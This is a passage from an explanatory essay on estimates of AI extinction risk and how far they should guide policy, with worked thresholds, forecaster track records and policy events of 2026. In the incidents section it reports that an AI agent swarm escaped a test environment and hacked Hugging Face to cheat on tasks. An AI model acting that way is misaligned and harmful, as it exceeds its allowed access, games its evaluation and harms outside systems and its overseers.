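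To break even, a year's delay would have to remove about 1.8% of the risk if p is 5%, and 23% if p is 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate. The dispute about p therefore matters far more for a delay than for a cheap precaution such as safety testing. Counting years of life instead of lives would make delay look better, because people who die of disease tend to be old, whereas extinction would kill children too.

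Some precautions don't hold up medicine. A government could restrict the most powerful general systems and leave specialised medical ones alone, though it would lose any cures that only the general systems could find. An online post, also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's model to temporary pauses. Such results can change easily. In August 2025 the post's author reported an error in the code that chose the best length of pause, and the corrected code favours a pause in some cases.

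### Precautions that backfire

A precaution can also increase the risk it is supposed to reduce. If one country pauses, a less careful developer elsewhere may take the lead. Suppose a pause has a 60% chance of removing 5% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 10% to it. On average, the pause adds 1% to the risk, so r is negative. A higher p then makes the pause look worse, and someone who puts the risk at 25% has five times as much reason to oppose it as someone who puts it at 5%.

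Some economists argue that faster progress could be safer. Jones cites work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell on a "time of perils", in which a society is advanced enough to endanger itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would shorten that period. This argument is plausible if the danger depends on how long the period lasts, but going faster makes things worse if each new capability brings its own danger and safety researchers need time to prepare for it.

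Some precautions could backfire, which is a reason to estimate the net effect of each one rather than reject them all. A unilateral pause could plausibly help a rival, but a requirement to report serious incidents seems less likely to do so.

### The share of risk a precaution removes

Researchers have put much work into estimating p and very little into estimating r, though an error in either has the same effect on the decision. In the main surveys, respondents estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but not how much a particular law or research programme would reduce the risk. Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters for the risk with and without a given policy, which would fill part of this gap.

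Economists have mostly had to assume a value for r. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even at LeCun's very low estimate of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But their calculation assumes that r is 100%, because it compares a risky future with one in which the risk has been eliminated. The result is therefore the most that society should pay for perfect safety, which nobody knows how to achieve.

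Jones lets the effectiveness of spending range from zero to almost complete, which is close to admitting that he doesn't know it. In his main case, spending 1% of a year's GDP, or about $290 billion, removes roughly 0.35% of the risk. In the worked example, $100 billion might remove 1%, about eight times better value. Neither assumption rests on evidence about AI, and the difference between them matters as much as whether the risk is 3% or 0.38%.

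Not knowing r is no reason to treat it as zero. If a research programme has a one-in-ten chance of removing 5% of the risk and otherwise achieves nothing, it removes 0.5% of the risk on average, and that is the figure to use for r. Researchers can also learn something about r long before anyone can check p, for example by testing whether a monitoring system catches AI models that misbehave. Such a test measures performance in the laboratory, so someone still has to judge how much of the real danger the test covers.

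A person's estimates of p and r may also be connected. Someone may put the risk at 80% because they think alignment is so hard that almost nothing will help, and so expect a given precaution to remove only 0.1% of that risk. Someone else may put the risk at 5% and expect the same precaution to remove 2% of it. The precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points on the first view and by 0.1 on the second, so the person with the lower estimate of the risk has slightly more reason to take it.

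## Whether estimates this uncertain should guide policy

An official deciding whether a precaution is worth taking needs a probability of catastrophe to compare with the action threshold, but the published estimates differ by factors of hundreds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They do not object to researchers making such forecasts or to companies using them privately.

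### The demand for a justification

If someone told you that aliens had an 80% chance of landing within ten years, you would ask why they thought so. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can answer only by pointing to past cases, using a model of how the event comes about, or asking you to trust their judgement.

Car insurers can use past cases to estimate a driver's risk. The estimate might change by 20% depending on which similar drivers they look at, but insurers can tolerate that. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

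Scientists can model the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and from the relation between size and frequency they can estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large it would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable model exists for AI. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by comparing its computing power with the brain's, but that comparison has no bearing on whether people will lose control of AI.

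The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor found that even after months of debate, the participants' written reasons contained the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

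They argue that a state needs more than this, because it should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a law against releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Such a law would certainly harm the companies and researchers who use these models, and they could fairly ask why they should accept that harm because of someone's guess.

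This is a good objection to a law whose only defence is a survey median. But people can also reasonably object to a risk that the state allows others to impose on them, so the principle doesn't automatically favour leaving AI alone. Officials who decide not to act also assume a probability. In the worked example of American lives, a $10 billion precaution that removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.02%. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if they refuse to name a probability.

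Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", along with faster responses to new evidence. Stronger defences against cyberattacks would probably qualify, since they are useful however AI develops. But the $10 billion precaution would fail this test if its only benefit were a lower risk of extinction. A government that followed the rule would reject such precautions, just as it would if it firmly believed the risk was close to zero.

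They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One commenter asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk turns out to be high.

### Doubt, bias and the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor think the published estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. They argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, that a high p(doom) can signal commitment among safety researchers, and that people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They accept that other biases could push estimates down, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof should fall on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

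A burden of proof determines who has to make the case and has no bearing on what is true. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent, but a neighbour deciding whether to lend the defendant a car should consider all the evidence. Likewise, an official who wants to know how large the risk is has to consider biases that could make estimates too high or too low.

Doubt about an estimate is also not a reason to lower it. Suppose an official starts at 5% and then decides that the odds could just as easily be ten times lower or ten times higher. The three possibilities are about 0.5%, 5% and 34%, which average about 13%. The official may still have good reasons to start much lower than 5%.

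Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the numbers, complaining that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But without numbers, people can miss a disagreement that matters. The $10 billion precaution is well worth taking if "negligible" means one in 1,000, but a waste of money if it means one in a billion. The two come closest to giving their own figure when they discuss Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist and put the risk at 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a figure of around 0.015%, just below the threshold for that precaution.

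They also want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' answers. After Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate made the news, Shendruk (2026) repeated the argument in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and saying that combining hunches only produces another hunch. As AI Impacts argues, though, a survey can still refute the claim that no experts are worried, even if it cannot measure the risk.

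### Whether anyone can show skill with rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters who can't explain their estimates for rare events can't rely on a good record instead, because no record could be long enough to show that such estimates are accurate. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports that probability, but G never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If F and G forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each would have to make around a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that F would get the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, each would need around a hundred million.

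These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and one of them may have better luck. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. A more direct check uses 300 unrelated events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance. If the forecasts were right, about three of the events should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. A few hundred questions can therefore expose someone who keeps saying 1% when the truth is one in a million.

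So overestimates of rare events are easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their other point about track records is stronger. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens were about to land, we would not be convinced, because the two subjects have so little in common. Similarly, a forecaster who is well calibrated on coups and earthquakes may be no better than anyone else at forecasting extinction from AI.

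They also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible will do best, on average, by reporting about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but fifty times the lower one. But that is the mean of the two, which is the right probability for someone who has to act now. Their worry about reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's answers, is more serious. Now that the tournament's medians are public, future participants can start from those.

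### How forecasters have done on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, because the results arrive within a few years and forecasters can build a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the tournament's 38 resolved questions, on which superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. For four measures of AI progress, the institute calculated the probability that participants had assigned in 2022 to the actual results.

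| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Both overestimated progress in green technology. For example, direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on green technology.

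Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combined judgements can be more accurate than individual ones, at least on questions where people know different things. But the median doesn't remove an error that most forecasters share, as the AI questions show.

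More recent forecasts have also been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own as a member of the institute's expert panel. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. In December 2024 the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems.

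Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or GDP. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and had argued in 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so the ranking is less reliable than a test with questions fixed in advance.

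Epoch AI, a research group, reports a test of that kind. Early in 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of the year. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for the FrontierMath benchmark (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and too low for a set of cybersecurity tasks (62%, against 82%). They did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected three leading companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the result was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

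Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year, but that some experts don't think the record shows a consistent error to correct.

### From capabilities to extinction

People who foresaw AI's progress could still be wrong about extinction. Capability forecasts can extend a measured trend, but no such trend exists for whether AI systems will seek power or whether governments will stop them. In the institute's eight-week project, sceptical and worried participants largely agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100, yet their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100.

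The tournament's record doesn't support either side, because the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that nobody has evidence for how to weight AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

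The record does justify a partial correction. Superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress in 2022 probably underestimated any risk that depends on it. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. By their own reasoning, underestimating progress could have made their estimate several times too low, but it can't account for the gap between their estimate and the 25% given by safety leaders.

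More of the forecasters' track record will be available in 2030. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

### Belief and Plausibility

If a single probability doesn't show how little anyone knows, an official could ask for more than one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a method from engineering that separates uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to ignorance.

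If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank, you know that at least one face in six has a star. Your "Belief" in rolling a star is therefore 17%. At most four faces could have one, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 67%. If you assume that the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 33%. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes entirely from ignorance, and it would close if you looked at the other faces.

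For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide 100% among evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first share, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. To get a probability, Lohn divides the evidence for a catastrophe by all the evidence for and against, leaving out the ignorance. Lohn then shows how the sceptics and the worried participants, who began their project at 0.1% and 25%, might have had the same Belief:

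| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried participants | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

On these figures, the groups differ only in how strong they find the case against catastrophe. An official would then know to ask why the sceptics feel so safe. Lohn doesn't claim the groups actually held these views. The worried participants cited cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out others, so their Belief was probably higher than the sceptics'.

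The conversion to a probability can turn limited evidence into certainty. An expert who assigns 20% to evidence for a catastrophe, nothing to evidence against it and 80% to ignorance gets a probability of 100%. The formula works for the die because the visible faces are a reasonable sample of the hidden ones, but nobody knows whether current evidence about AI is a reasonable sample of what we have yet to learn.

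Lohn also offers a way to discount experts' estimates. Suppose an expert assigns 20% to catastrophe and 80% against it, and an analyst considers that expert 30% reliable. The analyst then assigns 6% to catastrophe, 24% against it, and the remaining 70% to ignorance. This avoids treating a distrusted expert's 20% as proof of safety or of danger.

The last set of tools combines experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of safety, and another is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of safety. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The other 29% is conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so the weight on catastrophe becomes 3% divided by 71%, or 4.2%. A third method, logarithmic pooling, gives a compromise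 between the two estimates.

| What the rest of each expert's 100% means | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
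| Evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with independent evidence. AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, so pooling usually suits them better.

Lohn concedes that some combinations produce paradoxes. In an AI version of one devised by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert is 99% certain that people will keep control of powerful AI, another is 99% certain that nobody will ever build it, and each assigns the remaining 1% to extinction. Extinction is the only outcome they both allow, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.01% and a Plausibility of 100%.

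Lohn asks policymakers only to keep requesting a probability and add two questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers would show whether an expert's 5% is based on a lot of evidence or hardly any, and so whether more research is likely to change it. They would still be subjective, and experts have had less practice giving them than giving probabilities.

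An official who relies on Belief and Plausibility loses the guarantee of a clear instruction. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the die shows a star. At 10p it is worth buying even if you count only the known star, and at 80p it is a bad deal even if all the hidden faces have stars. At 40p, Belief and Plausibility don't settle whether to buy it. For AI, the range they leave undecided could be enormous. With the sceptics' figures in the first table, it would run from 0.05% to 50%, and only the cheapest of the four precautions in the worked example has a threshold outside it.

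High Plausibility is also easy to misread. Lohn thinks alarmingly large figures may motivate stronger policy, but a newspaper could easily report "99.85% plausible" as "almost certain". And when people know very little, many other outcomes are just as plausible, including an AI that cures most diseases.

### Plans that work in many futures

Officials can also keep ordinary probabilities but use a range of them. If every credible estimate lies between 0.1% and 10%, they can accept any precaution with a threshold below 0.1% and reject any with a threshold above 10%. For precautions with thresholds in between, they have to narrow the range or decide how cautious to be.

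Robust decision making starts from a plan rather than a prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend it for deep uncertainty, when the people involved don't know or can't agree on how likely future events are or how actions lead to results. Analysts test the plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for what the futures in which it fails have in common, and change the plan to prevent those failures.

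In one case, RAND tested a Californian water agency's plan, which ignored climate change, in 200 possible futures. The plan went well over budget in about 120 of them. Nearly all the overruns came from three conditions occurring together: much less rain, less of it reaching underground stores, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. Checking supplies every five years and acting if a gap opened cut the overruns to about 30. Adding more recycling and storage at the start cut them to 25. Even people who doubted climate change could support the result. The analysts chose the futures to cover the possibilities, not to reflect how likely each was, so the 120 overruns don't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

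The method can also show what someone would have to believe to prefer one option. When the US Congress debated renewing federal terrorism insurance in 2007, two government bodies concluded that the program would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that, without the program, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues found that the insurance saved money under almost any other assumption about those payments, and Congress renewed it.

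A small invented example shows how this might work for AI. The numbers are losses, in arbitrary units.

| Policy | If AI is easy to control | If AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| No new precautions | 0 | 100 |
| Safety tests, with power to halt development | 5 | 40 |
| A long pause now | 60 | 20 |

Testing is never the best policy in hindsight, but it loses at most 20 units compared with the best one, while the pause could lose 60 and doing nothing could lose 80. Testing also has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the chance that AI is hard to control between about 8% and 73%, so people who disagree widely about that chance could still agree on testing.

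The result depends on the size of the disaster. If every loss in the right-hand column were a hundred times larger, the pause would have the smallest possible regret, however unlikely that outcome was. Under a rule that ignores probability, the choice depends on the worst future listed, and someone has to choose which futures to list. Robust planning therefore still requires judgements of likelihood, though less precise ones.

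### Forecasts of what a policy would do

Like Karger and colleagues, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how the future would differ under different policies. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that this was possible for AI. The reader argued that we can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable simply to sell them, so there is no natural "no precautions" case. This makes a single p(doom) hard to define, but a forecaster can compare two specific laws without that baseline.

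Such forecasts are hard to make well. Suppose forecasters expect more AI accidents if a government passes a safety law. This might be because the law would cause accidents, or because governments pass such laws only when AI is already dangerous. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but did much worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now testing cause and effect in *Freeciv*, a strategy game where, unlike in the real world, researchers can go back to a saved point, change one decision and see what follows.

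Officials can also prepare to change their policies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that they be able to act early, scale up their response and adjust it as conditions change. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on signs that would trigger a review, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Sceptics and worried experts could accept the same trigger even if they disagree about whether it will ever occur.

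The water agency could check every five years because shortages develop slowly, but AI may advance too quickly for that. Sarma and colleagues warn that if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make the most important decisions before the evidence is available. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance, so a government that relies on triggers should prepare its response before the triggers are met.

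## How probability estimates have entered policy

Governments have acted even though researchers disagree about the size of the risk. There is little strong evidence that probability estimates led them to act, such as an official citing an estimate as a reason or a draft law that depends on one. A government acting a few weeks after an alarming estimate makes the news is weaker evidence. People have mostly used estimates to defend policies they already supported, and the best-documented causes of government action have been specific incidents.

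### Statements without a number

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make it a priority to reduce the chance that AI wipes out humanity, as it should with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date and recommends no policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 90%, which is probably one reason it attracted so many people who disagree about what to do.

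Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence out in her State of the Union address that September and called for an international panel on AI's risks and benefits. The statement cannot have prompted the European Union's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned of "a real risk" that AI progress will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" once AI does much of the research. They too gave no probability. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing progress down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Developing the tools requires less sacrifice than slowing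 down, so a lower estimate of the risk is enough to justify it, and people with very different estimates can agree on the request.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), supported by about 30 governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also summarises expert opinion in words. According to its executive summary, some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm could be severe. This summary represents the disagreement fairly, but an official cannot compare a "modest" chance with the cost of a precaution.

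### A proposal that cites the surveys

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The coalition would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It would also monitor any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

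Scher and colleagues open by saying that many experts see "around a 10% chance" of AI causing human extinction, and cite the survey by Grace and colleagues among their sources. The survey only partly supports this, because 10% was the median for one of its four questions and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Later in the paper they use the survey more carefully, reporting that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome and including the condition that AI first outperforms people at every task. They also quote Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% and Bengio's of 20%, but Amodei was describing a disaster on the scale of civilisation and Bengio a "catastrophic" outcome, either of which could fall short of extinction.

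Some argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable because society takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as nuclear accidents. That comparison depends on the time span and the benchmark. A 10% risk spread over a century is a thousand times the US nuclear regulator's benchmark for a large release of radioactive material, but only ten times its benchmark for core damage.

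Even if everyone accepted the 10% estimate, it would not show that a halt is better than, say, a licensing system. Scher and colleagues argue for a halt separately, on the grounds that nobody knows how to align superintelligent AI and a regulator would not know either. Their computing limit doesn't follow from the 10% estimate either. They say they chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

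All four lead authors work at Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and would probably support the agreement whatever the survey had found. To persuade readers less pessimistic than Soares, they ask how governments should respond even if the chance is "only" 10%.

### What 111 national security practitioners would accept

Few researchers have asked people close to government how much risk they would tolerate. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues did so in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026, including former under secretaries and retired generals. Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

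Survey respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also said how much risk of such a catastrophe would be acceptable in return for the benefits of leading the world in AI. The survey's main finding was that 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable.

That percentage leaves out half of the sample. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, and about a quarter of the people who were asked to name a limit said they were too uncertain to do so. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of people.

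| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No definite answer to both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase the question about limits in two ways, and the difference matters for the nine people in the second row. In the text, they say it asked how much catastrophic risk "society should accept". In a chart caption, they say respondents chose the range in which pursuing AI leadership would be "unacceptable". Suppose someone estimates the risk at 2% and chooses the range from 1% to 5%. If the caption is right, this person already considers the risk unacceptable. If the text is right, the person might accept any risk up to 5%, so 2% would be within the limit. Only the 45%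 would then have estimates clearly above their limits, which is not a majority even of those who answered.

Low limits on acceptable risk also contributed to the result as much as high estimates did. The largest group of respondents, 35%, would accept only a risk below 1%, while 12% set their limit at 20% or higher. Most respondents estimated the risk itself at below 5%, and a majority put the risk of extinction within 50 years at below 1%.

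The researchers found respondents through professional contacts and asked them to suggest others. They sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. They acknowledge that people who already see AI as an important policy issue may be over-represented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. These are reasons not to treat the answers as the opinion of the national security establishment, though they don't make the answers insincere.

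The organisers' publicity overstated the findings. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives the 61% figure without the number of people behind it. It also reports that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, although a median of 33% means that most thought it would not. By contrast, a press report, DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026), had an accurate headline about losing control of AI, since 87% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more.

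Respondents' views on policy were much more moderate than the 61% figure. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 12% wanted to prioritise safety strongly. Some people who think the risk has passed their own limit must therefore not have chosen that answer, perhaps because they doubt that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

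### September 2026

The most widely reported estimate of 2026 came from inside an AI company, after the political argument had begun. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI and to pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules.

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In posts that reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon accused the company and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that Coxon's complaint was that researchers can see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake.

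Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed the next day. Of the chance that AI could kill all humans, Hubinger wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Some coverage soon combined the two warnings. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, introduced its interview with Connor Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), by saying that Coxon had warned of human extinction by the end of the decade and that Hubinger had echoed the warning. But the end of the decade is about 2030, and Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036.

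Also on 9 September, the polling firm Data for Progress reported that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar proposal and 25% opposed it. The news site Common Dreams reported support of 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. Because the results came out a day after Coxon's resignation, most of the interviews probably took place before it. The poll combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so it doesn't show how many people would support either one alone.

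Sanders used the researchers' warnings, writing that AI's own developers "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He wrote only "could", where Hubinger had given an estimate of "more than 10%". The warnings gave Sanders a new argument for the bill, but they could not have prompted it, because the two politicians had announced it the week before.

On 12 September Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet (Choe, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*). He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could "greatly reduce the risk", but did not estimate by how much. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI work and xAI had agreed that development should slow.

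On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). His tone had softened by early November, when Reuters quoted him in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He named no level of risk that would justify guardrails.

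### Incidents, hacking and China

Incidents have the clearest link to official action. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Within two weeks, the hack had led advocacy groups to ask for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee to request a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general to tell OpenAI to preserve its records. Martin, a former Treasury official, ranks the hack first among the reasons public opinion changed, followed by evidence that people had tried to use AI for bioweapons research, and then by a gradual build-up that included warnings from scientists.

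A contract dispute also led to proposed legislation. Early in 2026, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over the use of AI for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Within a few months, members of Congress had introduced three bills that would write Anthropic's restrictions into law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved narrower language forbidding AI to make nuclear launch decisions. Of the national security practitioners, 96% agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, a rule people can support without estimating the chance of extinction.

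The reasons for the government's actions in June 2026 are harder to establish. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes both steps.

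The timing suggests, though only weakly, that officials were worried about hacking. Anthropic had launched new models three days earlier, and in April it had restricted a model of the same class because of its hacking ability. Export controls are also used to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, which doesn't require an estimate of extinction risk. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders have little chance of finding out whether any such estimate played a part.

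Rivalry with China, however, has mostly pushed policy toward faster adoption of AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This statement compares two expected losses without giving a figure for either. In June, the same month as the export controls, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models more quickly.

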